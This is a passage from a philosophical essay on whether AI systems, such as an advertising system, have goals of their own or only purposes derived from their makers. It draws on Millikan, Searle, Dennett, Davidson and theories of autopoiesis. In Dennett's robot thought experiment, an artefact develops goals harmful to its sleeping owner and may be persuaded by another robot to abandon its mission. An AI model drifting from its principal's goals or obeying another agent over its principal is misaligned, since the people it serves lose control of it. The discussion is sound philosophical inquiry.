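The simplest theory is that an artefact's function is whatever its maker intended it to do. Johnson cites Aristotle's version of the underlying idea, that the products of a craft originate in the producer and not in themselves. In her own version, designers put "intentionality", the philosophical term for being directed at something, into an artefact. The designers of a search engine, for example, don't decide what it will return for every query, but they set it up to turn queries into results of a certain kind. She adds that this intentionality is inactive until a user types something in, so the user's intentions matter too.

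This theory has the advantage of explaining how an artefact can fail at its purpose. The reversed Menace is faulty because Michie wanted a machine that learned to win, and a flying machine that never leaves the ground is still for flying. On this view, Facebook's advertising system is for showing people advertisements they are likely to respond to. Sending advertisements for lumber jobs to men was not one of its functions, since there is no sign that anyone intended it.

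But a large system has many makers, who may intend different things. An engineer who improves the click predictor may mainly want a promotion. Even one person's intentions form a chain: she adjusts the ranking to get more clicks, so that advertisers will pay, so that the company makes a profit. The theory needs a way to decide which of these goals is the function. It also has difficulty explaining things that acquire uses their makers didn't intend. Aspirin went on sale as a painkiller, and doctors now prescribe it to prevent blood clots.

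John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), gives makers no special authority. He holds that functions always depend on observers and users, who assign them according to their own interests. Johnson mentions a tribesman who picks up a stick and throws it at an animal. On Searle's view, the stick becomes a spear because the tribesman uses it as one. Searle says the same about the heart. It is a fact that the heart pumps blood, but to call pumping its *function* is to add that we value survival. If we valued thumping noises above everything else, we could say that the heart's function was to thump.

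The advertising system then has as many functions as there are people with a use for it. Meta uses it to earn money, and a shoe shop uses it to sell shoes. Ali and colleagues bought advertisements to study who saw them, so for them the system was the subject of an experiment. Step 2 becomes easy to defend, because every function of every artefact depends on somebody's attitudes.

Searle's view supports the derivative-agency argument, but it also implies that the functions of a bacterium's parts depend on observers. A defender who accepts it therefore can't contrast the machine with the organism by saying that only the machine gets its functions from outside. Searle does distinguish both from conscious beings, whose beliefs and desires don't depend on how anyone interprets them. The objection to the advertising system would then be that it has no mind, which is a different argument and would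 apply even if nobody had made the system.

Larry Wright's paper "Functions" (1973) ties function to explanation instead. He proposes that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

On Wright's theory, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, which natural selection favoured, and a saucepan has a handle because it lets people lift the pan. An artefact's function on this theory usually matches its maker's intention, but the two can differ when people keep a feature for a reason other than the one they introduced it for. For example, an engineer might move the label on an advertisement to make the page tidier. If the company tests the new layout, finds that clicks have gone up, and keeps it for that reason, then getting clicks is now the label's function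 on Wright's theory. To agree, a defender of the maker's-intention theory would have to count the managers who kept the label there as its makers.

Wright's conditions are too broad as they stand. Christopher Boorse gave the counterexample of a scientist who notices a leak in a hose of chlorine gas but passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and he is unconscious because of the leak. But nobody would say that the leak's purpose is to knock out scientists.

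Ruth Millikan's theory of "proper functions", in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), avoids this result. She distinguishes two kinds of proper function. An item has a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier items and exists partly because those items had a certain effect. Screwdrivers have the direct proper function of turning screws because manufacturers copied a design that turned them. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no such function.

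The first screwdriver was not a copy of anything either, and Millikan explains such cases with derived proper functions. A thing has a derived proper function if it was produced by a device that has a function of its own and normally performs that function by producing things of this sort. For example, a chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match the animal's skin to the background. On an odd brown branch, the skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The new pattern still has the function of matching that branch, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it. Millikan treats inventions similarly. An intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, often by making something, and the thing made gets a derived function from the intention.

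On this theory, the advertising system has functions of both kinds. The first version got its functions from the intentions of the engineers who built it. Since then, the company has copied much of the code from version to version and discarded what did badly in tests. Some parts now exist partly because earlier copies brought in clicks, which gives them direct functions too. When the predictor estimates a 1.5% chance that a certain user will click on a certain advertisement, the estimate has the derived function of matching how often people like that user click, even though no one ever had an intention about that number.

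Step 2 and Millikan use "derived" in different senses. In step 2, a thing's purpose is derived if the thing has it only because some *other agent* intends it to have that purpose. In Millikan's sense, a derived proper function only has to come from another device with a function, and that device can be part of the same animal. The brown pattern has a derived proper function, but it hides the chameleon that produced it, and no other agent has any intentions about it. So a function can be derived in Millikan's sense without being a purpose that belongs to someone else.

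A defender of step 2 can reply that the chain in the advertising system does go through other agents, because managers decided to keep whatever scored best. That is true, and Popa makes a similar point when she compares AI with evolution, saying that some behaviours survive and others don't, but a human design guides the process. But the managers' intentions are much less specific than the resulting functions. The managers are like a farmer who saves seed from her best plants without knowing what made them grow well. She intended to have better plants, but if the reason is a thicker root, she has to discover what the root does for them. Engineers can be in the same position with a feature that survived testing for reasons nobody understood at the time.

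All of these theories are about what a thing is for, not whether it pursues anything. A paperweight is for holding down paper but pursues nothing. The reversed Menace reliably adjusts its play towards losing, although its maker wanted a machine that won. On the maker's-intention theory, its purpose is to win and it is failing, but we still need to describe what it is getting better at. If we can legitimately call that a goal, then a machine's goal can differ from the purpose its maker gave it, and showing that the purpose is derived would not show that the machine pursues nothing.

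### The baker's motive and the bread's function

People often make things for profit without profit becoming the purpose of those things. A baker may work only for the money and not care whether anyone eats, but the function of her bread is still to feed people. So the owners' desire for profit isn't enough to give the advertising system a purpose, as the original wording of the derivative-agency argument implies it is.

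One way to separate a baker's motive from the purpose of her bread is to ask what would count as a failure. If she bulks out a loaf with sawdust and sells it at a good price, she makes money but the bread is bad. If she has to sell a decent loaf at a loss, the business suffers, though nothing is wrong with the loaf. Her motive could also change without changing what the bread is for. If she gave up the shop and baked the same loaves for a charity, they would still be for eating.

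The advertising system seems to pass the same test. Suppose every thousand showings bring in $25 and cost $10. If a rise in electricity prices pushes the cost to $30, the owner loses $5 per thousand, but the software still chooses advertisements as well as before. If a fault makes the system charge advertisers twice for some clicks, profits rise until somebody notices, but the engineers would rightly call it a bug. So the system's purpose seems to be matching advertisements with people who will respond, and profit seems to be the owner's motive for having it.

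Wright's theory blurs the contrast. The platform is there because it makes a profit, and the profit is a consequence of its being there, so profit appears to meet both of his conditions. The same goes for the bread, which is on the shelf because loaves like it make money. Wright could reply that a thing often has a chain of functions. The heart pumps blood, which delivers oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. Similarly, bread makes money *by* feeding people, or at least by being something people expect to feed them. On this view, the baker example shows that bread has a nearer function than profit, but it doesn't rule out profit as a function.

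Making money is part of the function of some machines. A slot machine that pays out more than it takes in is malfunctioning. The advertising system falls between the slot machine and the loaf. The auction ranks advertisements partly by how much the advertiser will pay, and engineers may adjust the system to raise revenue per thousand showings, so revenue is arguably one of its functions. The case for profit is weaker, because the ranking formula doesn't include wages, taxes or the electricity bill.

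The defender of the derivative-agency argument can concede all of this. The bread's function may be to feed people rather than to enrich the baker, but bakers and eaters gave it that function. Likewise, if the advertising system is for matching advertisements with people, that is because people wanted a machine that did so. This is a good reply, and the baker example does not refute the repaired version of step 1, which says only that the system has its purposes because some people want something from it.

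The concession does weaken a more popular version of the argument, in which the system's pursuit of clicks is just the company's pursuit of money. The company may not care about clicks, and would switch to something else if it paid better. The system responds to clicks and would go on doing so even if the company were losing money, until somebody changed it. The owner's wish for profit explains why a system that seeks clicks exists, but it doesn't describe well what the system does from one auction to the next.

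Some philosophers would say the system acts only as part of us. Johnson calls an artefact "effectively a prosthetic" and holds that designer, artefact and user act together. In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) understands AI as an extension of human agency. This view fits the case of a person who types a query into a search engine and gets what she wanted. It is less clear whose agency the advertising system extends when it picks one of two competing advertisements for a user who came to look at a friend's photographs. Perhaps it extends the agency of Meta and the winning advertiser. Even if it does, the system might be an agent too, since a guide dog is an agent and also extends what its owner can do.

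The comparison with bread also has a limit that helps the other side. A loaf on a shelf does nothing to get itself eaten, whereas the advertising system changes what it shows when people stop clicking. Like bread, the system has a function, but it also behaves in a way that tends to bring about a result. When it works as intended, the result and the function are the same, so it is easy to mistake a fact about where the function came from for a fact about whether the behaviour is really goal-directed.

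The defender's best remaining option is to insist that purposes have to start somewhere, and that they start with people's intentions. Millikan would disagree, because on her theory people's intentions also have functions, which derive from brain mechanisms that exist because of natural selection.

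## Whether human purposes are also derived

If natural selection gave human intentions their functions, people's purposes also have an outside source, and the contrast between people and machines seems weaker. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this objection in the 1980s against colleagues who thought that whatever meaning machines have comes from us. That dispute was mainly about meaning, so applying the objection to purpose requires a further argument.

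### Original, derived and as-if

Intentionality, or being about something, is broader than intending to do something. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987), a short encyclopaedia entry, opens with the example of a belief, which can be about icebergs, whereas an iceberg is not about anything. Sentences and maps are about things too, but many philosophers think this is only because people make and use them. The ink marks in "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people with beliefs about him use them to communicate. On this view, the sentence has derived intentionality and the beliefs have original intentionality.

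The entry credits John Haugeland with discussing the distinction, and illustrates it with an encyclopaedia loaded into a computer with a program for answering questions. Users may feel that they are talking to someone, but the computer is still a tool, and its answers have meaning only because of what people do with them. A chess computer has less slavish goals, such as beating its opponent, and some of its internal states track the board. Most people would still call those goals derived. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument".

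John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), adds a third class. He compares the statements that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The first is true because of a conscious feeling, which has what he calls intrinsic intentionality. The third is also literally true, but the French sentence gets its meaning from French speakers. The statement about the lawn is a figure of speech. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality.

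The derivative-agency argument conflates the cases of the French sentence and the lawn. In step 2, the advertising system's purposes are real but supplied by people, like the meaning of the French sentence. In step 4, they are merely metaphorical, like the lawn's thirst. But if "the system wants clicks" is like the statement about French, it is literally true. If it is like the statement about the lawn, the system has no such purpose, so its builders can't have given it one, just as the gardener who sowed the lawn didn't give it a derived thirst.

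A defender can avoid the confusion by saying that the system's function is real and derived, while talk of its *wanting* anything is as-if. This position is consistent and probably close to Searle's own, since he considers it a harmless metaphor to say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that a carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture. But on this view, the wanting is as-if because the system has no mental states, regardless of who made it.

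### From meaning to purpose

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, calls our tools "extensions of our purposes" and thinks this is why we find it natural to describe them as if they had minds. There is good reason to treat meaning and purpose together, because a desire is about whatever would satisfy it, so a purpose in the sense of a desire is already a case of intentionality. Purposes, like other cases of intentionality, can also be directed at things that do not or could not exist. Dennett and Haugeland point out that a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. Similarly, a perpetual-motion machine is for producing endless energy, although nothing could do that.

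The comparison is weaker when the artefact does something. French speakers could agree that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very tired" without changing the ink on the page. A similar agreement at Meta could perhaps change what the advertising system is *for*, but not which advertisements it favours. So the step from meaning to purpose seems sound if "purpose" means function, but not if it means the result the system's behaviour tends to bring about.

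### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) starts with an American drinks machine that contains a device for accepting quarters. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a physical state that we might say means "this is a US quarter". Occasionally a metal slug puts it into the same state, and we call that a mistake. The laws of physics apply equally to the slug and the quarter, so we can't use them to identify the mistake. Accepting the slug is a mistake because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to take quarters.

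Now suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck some of Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not distinguish them. The device accepts the Panamanian coins by going into the same state as before, but in Dennett's story the US quarter is now the slug. If the device accepts 97 quarters and 3 quarter-balboas in a week, it has made 3 mistakes by American standards and 97 by Panamanian ones, although nothing inside it has changed.

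Dennett, like Millikan, thinks the meaning changes when somebody selects the machine for its new job. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the machine is right the first time it accepts one. If it went to Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though people may soon find a use for it.

Fodor and his allies could accept all this, because they thought talk of a vending machine's perceptions was only a manner of speaking, but they would not say the same about a person. Dennett imagines that Jones, who grew up with horses, finds himself on a planet of "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality think there must be an answer, even if nobody can discover it.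 Dennett thinks that if a person's history and behaviour don't settle the question, there is no further fact that does, just as there is none for the vending machine.

The vending machine fits step 2 very well, since its standard of success changes with its owners. It is less useful as a model of the advertising system, because it doesn't look for quarters and does nothing if they stop arriving.

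### A robot with a sleeping owner

In Dennett's other thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule. You could install it somewhere with plenty of sunlight and water, but somebody might build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot that can carry the capsule, find energy and move away from danger.

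You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots with sleeping owners, and have to compete with them for fuel or form alliances. You built it only to keep you alive, but it will develop secondary goals, some of which may lead it into projects that last a century. Some of these may be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission of keeping you alive.

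Dennett argues that if artefacts can have only derived intentionality, so that this robot never really decides or plans anything, then neither do we. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described living bodies as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't react to a predator, but genes that helped build bodies able to do so left more copies. The copying of genes explains why we exist, much as the owner's wish to reach 2401 explains why the robot exists. We can also act against the copying of our genes, as people do when they use contraception.

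This leaves the defender of step 3 with a dilemma. If a derived purpose can be real and a thing's own, the robot can have purposes of its own. Otherwise, people don't have any either. Dennett takes the first option, holding that human intentionality is both real and derived.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four claims in a later version of Dennett's argument: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. It argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. The claims fit together badly, because it makes little sense to say that people have only derived intentionality if it is no different from the original kind. In the 1987 essay, Dennett also says that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural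 selection.

However, the dilemma depends only on the comparison between the robot and us, not on any of the four. The most promising way to resist it is to find a relevant difference between the two.

### Natural selection intends nothing

Unlike the robot's owner, natural selection has no intentions. Searle argues that Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from the account of how living things came about. If he is right, there is nobody our purposes could derive from.

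Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and that natural selection has no foresight. He still thinks it is useful, even unavoidable, to talk about what "Mother Nature" had in mind, because there are reasons why some designs survived. Von Bülow (2014) replies in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that this way of talking attributes more to Mother Nature than it needs to. If we imagine her with desires, she simply does what she desires, so adding beliefs explains nothing more.

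Searle's reply defeats the claim that human purposes are derived, at least in step 2's sense, because natural selection is not an agent. A defender of step 3 can therefore say that people have original purposes and the robot does not.

But the defender still has to explain why a purpose should be genuine if a mindless process produced it, but not if somebody produced it deliberately. Scientists who want something that swims towards sugar might assemble a bacterium molecule by molecule, as an exact copy of one from a pond. Both bacteria would swim towards sugar and change direction when the concentration falls. If step 3 is right, the one from the pond may be an agent but its copy can't be, and it is hard to see how the scientists' wish could make that difference. The defender might say that the copy swims towards sugar because of how it is built, and that the scientists' wish explains only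 why it is built that way. But then the copy's purpose would not be derived, and the same could be said of the advertising system's pursuit of clicks.

For Searle, whether a system has intrinsic intentionality depends on its causal powers, not on whether someone made it. In his 1980 paper, he argues that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, and that any mechanism that does produce it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. On his view, an engineer who built such a mechanism would have made something with intrinsic intentionality, whatever the engineer wanted it for. He would also deny that running a program is enough for intentionality even if the program came about by chance.

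His examples of as-if intentionality support this reading. He quotes a pharmacology journal that describes the gut as an intelligent organ with a "highly developed decision making ability", and says this is plainly as-if. But the gut evolved without a designer, so if talk of its decisions is only a metaphor, the reason can't be that its purposes belong to somebody else.

Searle also argues that anyone who rejects the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality must conclude that everything has a mind. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and was following the rule S = ½gt², where S is the distance fallen, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. This is a fair objection to treating every regularity as a goal, but it has less force against the view that only things that compensate for disturbances have goals. Dennett's robot, for example,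 would look for another way down if it landed on a ledge, whereas a stone would stay there.

### Millikan's purposes without an intender

Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection gave us our purposes, but on her theory they don't need an intender, real or metaphorical, and so are not derived.

Millikan also thinks Dennett has the order of explanation backwards. He treats reading an organism's design as a kind of interpretation, so where two readings are equally good, there is no fact about which is correct. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she answers that what natural selection favoured a trait for is a matter of history. That history may be vague in places, but it isn't indeterminate just because we may have lost the evidence for it.

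Millikan argues that a little intelligent behaviour is a reason to expect more only if something has designed the creature to behave intelligently. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks on it match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. If the marks were accidental, you would have no reason to expect the match to continue. So when we predict a creature's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, we are assuming something about its history.

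Millikan's theory gives people purposes that no other agent intended, but it doesn't take any away from machines. She also counts design as a source of purposes when the designer is itself a product of natural selection, as engineers are. In one of her examples, we can predict that a smoke alarm will sound when there is smoke, without knowing what is inside it, because we know what it is designed to do. On her theory, the robot's purposes and ours have different histories but are equally real.

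### Whether a designer explains more than evolution does

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, defends the difference between human and machine intentionality by examining the word "derived". He proposes that a computer's intentionality is derived from, or "parasitic" on, its programmer's because the programmer's design is enough by itself to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Being part of the explanation would not be enough. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his carefulness.

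He then argues that natural selection doesn't explain our minds in this way. Natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood, but to conclude that the organ in your chest is for pumping blood, we need to know that it is a heart. Identifying hearts by their function would be circular, since the function is what we are trying to explain. We can't identify them by shape, because a fish's heart is built differently from a crocodile's, and a badly deformed heart is still a heart. Common descent doesn't settle an organ's type either, since an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg are versions of the same limb, but only one is a wing. Nanay thinks corkscrews avoid this problem because their makers designed things of that type to open bottles.

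If the argument works, natural selection cannot explain what any heart is for, though many biologists and philosophers think it does. The argument also sets a high standard for calling a machine's intentionality derived. A programmer's design may well be enough to explain what a tax calculator is supposed to do, but it cannot fully explain what each of the click predictor's estimates stands for, because that also depends on what millions of users did.

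Nanay mentions another difficulty for Dennett, Elliott Sober's argument that natural selection eliminates organisms but does not explain why a surviving one has the traits it has. Suppose an animal inherits a useful trait from its mother, and its uncle dies because he lacked it. The animal has the trait because of a mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if the uncle had lived. Philosophers disagree about whether Sober's argument holds once selection has built up changes over many generations. But managers who test two versions of a program and discard the worse one are also eliminating. If elimination doesn't explain the survivors' traits, the managers' choices explain less about the surviving version than the derivative-agency argument suggests.

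Nanay says that anyone who wants to know whether computers' intentionality resembles ours must look at how they work, and he does not claim to have shown that they can't think. He notes that some systems acquire impressive capacities that nobody built in. In correspondence with Dennett, the philosopher Fred Dretske went further, suggesting that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning.

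### Purposes have to start somewhere

Suppose that every purpose were a derived one:

1. Anything that has a purpose has it because some other agent intends it to.
2. An agent that intends something has a purpose of its own.
3. So behind every purpose there is an earlier one, belonging to some other agent.

The chain of purposes can't go back for ever, at least on Earth, where life is only about four billion years old and agents with intentions are much more recent. It can't run in a circle either. Two people can give each other things to do, but neither could have got a first purpose that way, because each would have had to wait for the other. So if there are any purposes at all, at least one began without anyone intending it.

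A religious believer might end the chain of derived purposes with God. On that view at least one agent has original purposes, though that agent need not be human. Few believers who think God made people for a purpose conclude that people are not agents. Dennett ends the chain with natural selection. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* takes the phrase in its title from an 1868 critic, who objected that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. Dennett thinks this was an accurate summary of the theory, and that it is true.

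The regress supports the defender's claim that purposes must start somewhere, but not the further claim that they start with people's intentions, since animals were looking for food long before people existed. The regress also removes one reason for thinking that a machine could never have an original purpose, namely that purpose can come only from something that already has it. If original purposes once arose where there were none, no general principle prevents them from arising again in a machine.

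The regress does not refute the derivative-agency argument, because that argument does not require every purpose to be derived. It is only about AI systems, whose makers already had purposes. Whether training can produce purposes that those makers did not supply is a question for experiment, which the regress does not help answer.

### Swampman

One way to test how much the origin of a purpose matters is to consider something with no past. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a case in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and goes home to write what look like articles on philosophy.

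Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise anybody, because he had never met anybody, and that the sounds he made would mean nothing. Theories that base purposes on history, such as Millikan's, similarly imply that his heart is not for pumping blood and his hand is not for holding a pen, because there were no earlier Swampmen for natural selection to favour. On Searle's view, by contrast, Swampman should be able to feel thirsty from the moment he exists, because his brain has the same causal powers as Davidson's.

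Most people would probably side with Searle here. A man who walks to the kitchen, finds the tap broken and tries the bathroom seems to be looking for water, and it would be strange to stop describing him that way after learning about the lightning. But Millikan and Dennett both give the case little weight. Dennett compares it to asking physicists whether they would still call something a magnet if it attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment of ordinary magnets. He thinks they would be more worried that their whole picture of magnetism was in trouble. Millikan adds that nothing behaves rationally by accident, and that if we knew something's sensible behaviour so far had been a fluke, we would be foolish to expect it to continue.

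These are good reasons not to expect a Swampman, but they don't settle whether history is part of what having a purpose *is* or only the usual way of getting one. Millikan takes the first view, holding that an intentional system simply is a designed system. If the second view is right, the wrong kind of history isn't enough to disqualify a machine from having a purpose.

A mechanical Swampman makes the problem for step 3 clearer. Suppose that lightning hits a scrapyard and produces an exact copy of Dennett's robot, with an empty capsule. It looks for fuel, avoids floods and bargains with other robots, though nobody wanted it to do any of this. If it has purposes, they are original, so it may be an agent even though its factory-built twin, which behaves identically, can't be one. The twin would be ruled out only because somebody wanted it to behave that way.

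The defender will probably prefer to say that the scrapyard robot has no purposes. But then the problem can't be that its purposes belong to somebody else. It must lack something, such as consciousness, that the factory-built robot also lacks, no matter who built it or why. The defender can't appeal to history either, because on Millikan's theory the robot that somebody built for a reason has purposes and the scrapyard robot doesn't.

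## Whether only living things have goals of their own

Both robots may lack a life to keep going. They look for fuel, but they don't grow or heal. Several philosophers and biologists think this difference separates an organism's goals from a machine's. On their view, a goal belongs to a system when the system's continued existence depends on meeting it. A bacterium dies if it finds no food, so finding food is its own goal, however it came about.

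### Kant's watch and Kant's tree

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), contrasted organisms with watches. In a watch, one wheel makes another move, but no wheel produces another wheel. The watch doesn't replace a missing part, mend itself, or make other watches. A watchmaker with an idea of the whole put its parts together. A tree turns what it takes in into its own kind of material. It produces leaves that keep it alive, and repeatedly stripping them off would kill it. Each part of the tree exists because of the others and for their sake.

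Kant supports the self-maintenance view less than this suggests. In §§75–77 of the *Critique*, he says that we can't think of organised things without thinking that they were produced intentionally. He takes this to be a fact about how human minds must judge organisms, which doesn't give us knowledge that anyone designed them. Someone who wants to say that the tree has purposes without a designer can use his description of it, but has to reject or reinterpret what he says about our minds.

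### Self-production

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea a modern form. They called living things autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components, including the boundary that holds them together. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how this works in a single cell:

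1. The cell's metabolism makes large molecules such as proteins and lipids.
2. These molecules fold and fit together properly only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell keeps within narrow limits.
3. The cell does this by controlling what crosses its membrane, which consists of molecules from the first step.

If any of the three stops, the others soon stop too. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it draws in fuel and oxygen, but it doesn't make the wick.

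Maturana and Varela originally regarded talk of purpose as an observer's way of describing a living system, and didn't think that self-production gave cells purposes. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* traces the change to a 2002 paper by Varela and Andreas Weber, which drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas had pointed out that an organism, unlike a stone, exists only as long as it keeps doing something, so there is something it has to do and can fail to do. Barrett thinks that the accounts of value and norms that grew out of this idea are problematically ambiguous.

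### Three conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), take the loose description of an agent that Popa borrowed and make each part of it stricter:

- **Individuality.** The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
- **Being the source of activity.** The system must change the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in much the same way, but the diver's own muscles started the fall.
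- **Norms.** There must be a standard that the system can fail to meet, and the standard must come from the system itself. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

The first condition is meant to avoid a regress. If an observer has to say where an agent begins and ends, the observer must be an individual too, and we would need a second observer to do the same for the first.

The stricter version of the third condition matters most for the derivative-agency argument. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not be treated as a model of agency. Popa can therefore hold that AI systems have minimal agency, although their goals belong to people, only on the loose description.

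The table applies the conditions to five cases. The first four verdicts are from Barandiaran and colleagues, and the fifth comes from applying their conditions to the advertising system.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent in this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water seeping through a cell's membrane | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
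| A kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An advertising system choosing an advertisement | Doubtful | Mostly | No | No |

The verdicts are about particular interactions, so the same kitten is an agent when it chases a leaf.

The bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, which makes it an individual. It is the source of its swimming because it adjusts the rotation of its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it, as the sugar concentration around it changes. It needs the sugar to keep making itself, and that need sets the norm for its swimming.

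Even the bacterium is not an entirely clear case. In 1969 the microbiologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can barely use as food, because its receptors respond to them whether or not they benefit the cell. *Defining Agency* uses a more careful example, a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. But the paper leaves open whether mechanisms that help an organism but work independently of the rest of it, such as reflexes, count as agency. If they don't, neither does some of the best-studied bacterial swimming, but if they do, a system can be an agent even when the mechanism behind its behaviour works the same way whether or not it helps the system survive.

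The advertising system does fairly well on the second condition. It selects which advertisement appears, and retraining changes how it selects, although a user has to open a page first. Its individuality is harder to judge. The predictor depends on records of clicks, the clicks depend on advertisements being shown, and the auction that places the advertisements depends on the predictor. But this loop doesn't produce the servers or the code, and a predictor that gets no new clicks goes out of date but doesn't fall apart. We could include the revenue, the electricity bills and the engineers in the loop, but then the self-maintaining system would be the company, not its software. The system clearly fails the third condition, because people set the auction rule and the training objective.

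### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger goes further and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and are extremely unlikely to become proper agents with anything like present methods. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

The first is self-production. An organism's basic goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. According to Jaeger, an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when engineers specify them very indirectly through training data. An algorithm also does no work to persist, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance.

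The second is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes specify the enzymes that read the genes.

The third difference is that organisms live in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a large world, while algorithms operate in a small one. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out which problems matter before it can solve them. An algorithm's world is small because its code, data format and target define every problem it could meet.

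Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy, but thinks they have these only on behalf of a real agent. He would drop the term "AI agent" and rename the field "algorithmic mimicry".

Only the first difference directly concerns whose goals they are. The second helps explain why programs don't build their own computers, but it is hard to see why being easy to copy should stop a system from having its own goals. If surgeons could move a person's mind into a new body, few of us would conclude that her ambitions had never been hers.

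The third difference looks doubtful as a claim about what AI systems can do. Jaeger wrote that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity and that a purely formal system has no room for double meanings, but chatbots now routinely explain puns. Chai and Railton describe an AI agent that is asked to buy a cinema ticket. It looks up showings and reviews, considers what the user has liked before, and buys the ticket, although nobody told it which information was relevant. Jaeger could reply that this is only good mimicry, but then the difference is no longer about ability, and his case depends on self-production. A bacterium also doesn't seem to work out for itself what matters, since by Jaeger's own account evolution equipped it with mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins.

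Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, come closer to the derivative-agency argument. They conclude that any agency machines appear to show is that of the people who created them. They also ask whether the system or its creator would judge if an AI system's action had succeeded. In their view, only cells are capable of minimal agency, which excludes even viruses because they need a host cell to replicate.

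### An account that leaves survival out

Chai and Railton's seven capacities are the abilities to represent the world, have goals, form expectations, make decisions, plan, learn from mistakes, and do all this more or less without outside control. The list does not include staying alive. Chai and Railton group these capacities together because a system that has them can pursue a goal over time and as circumstances change.

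They do use survival to explain how agency arose. The earliest agents had to get what they needed to survive and reproduce, and agency is useful for that, so it could evolve out of parts that were not agents. This explains why agents exist without making survival part of what an agent is. Similarly, a love letter is writing even though the earliest known writing was mostly for keeping accounts.

Chai and Railton discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The example shows how far goal-directed behaviour can go without any threat to survival. AlphaZero's developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. People gave it the goal of winning, and losing never put it in danger, but it would be very hard to explain its moves without mentioning that goal.

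A defender of the self-maintenance view can answer that losing a game is not bad *for* AlphaZero, whereas a lack of food is bad for a bacterium. That seems right, but whether an outcome is good for something is a separate question from whether it is pursuing that outcome. People often pursue things that aren't good for them.

### Goals that shorten lives

A smoker wants a cigarette, a mountaineer wants to climb a dangerous peak, and a hunger striker refuses food for a political cause. These goals are clearly their own, but none of these people needs to achieve their goal to survive, and the hunger striker can survive only by giving hers up.

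Jaeger says in a footnote that most cases of self-sacrifice make sense because the organism's offspring, relatives or other members of its species benefit. This fits the female octopus, which typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. But it explains her behaviour by what helped her ancestors leave descendants, while the self-maintenance view was supposed to depend on her own continued existence. Once the view explains behaviour by ancestors' success, it becomes a theory about history, rather like Millikan's, and on Millikan's theory machines can have purposes too.

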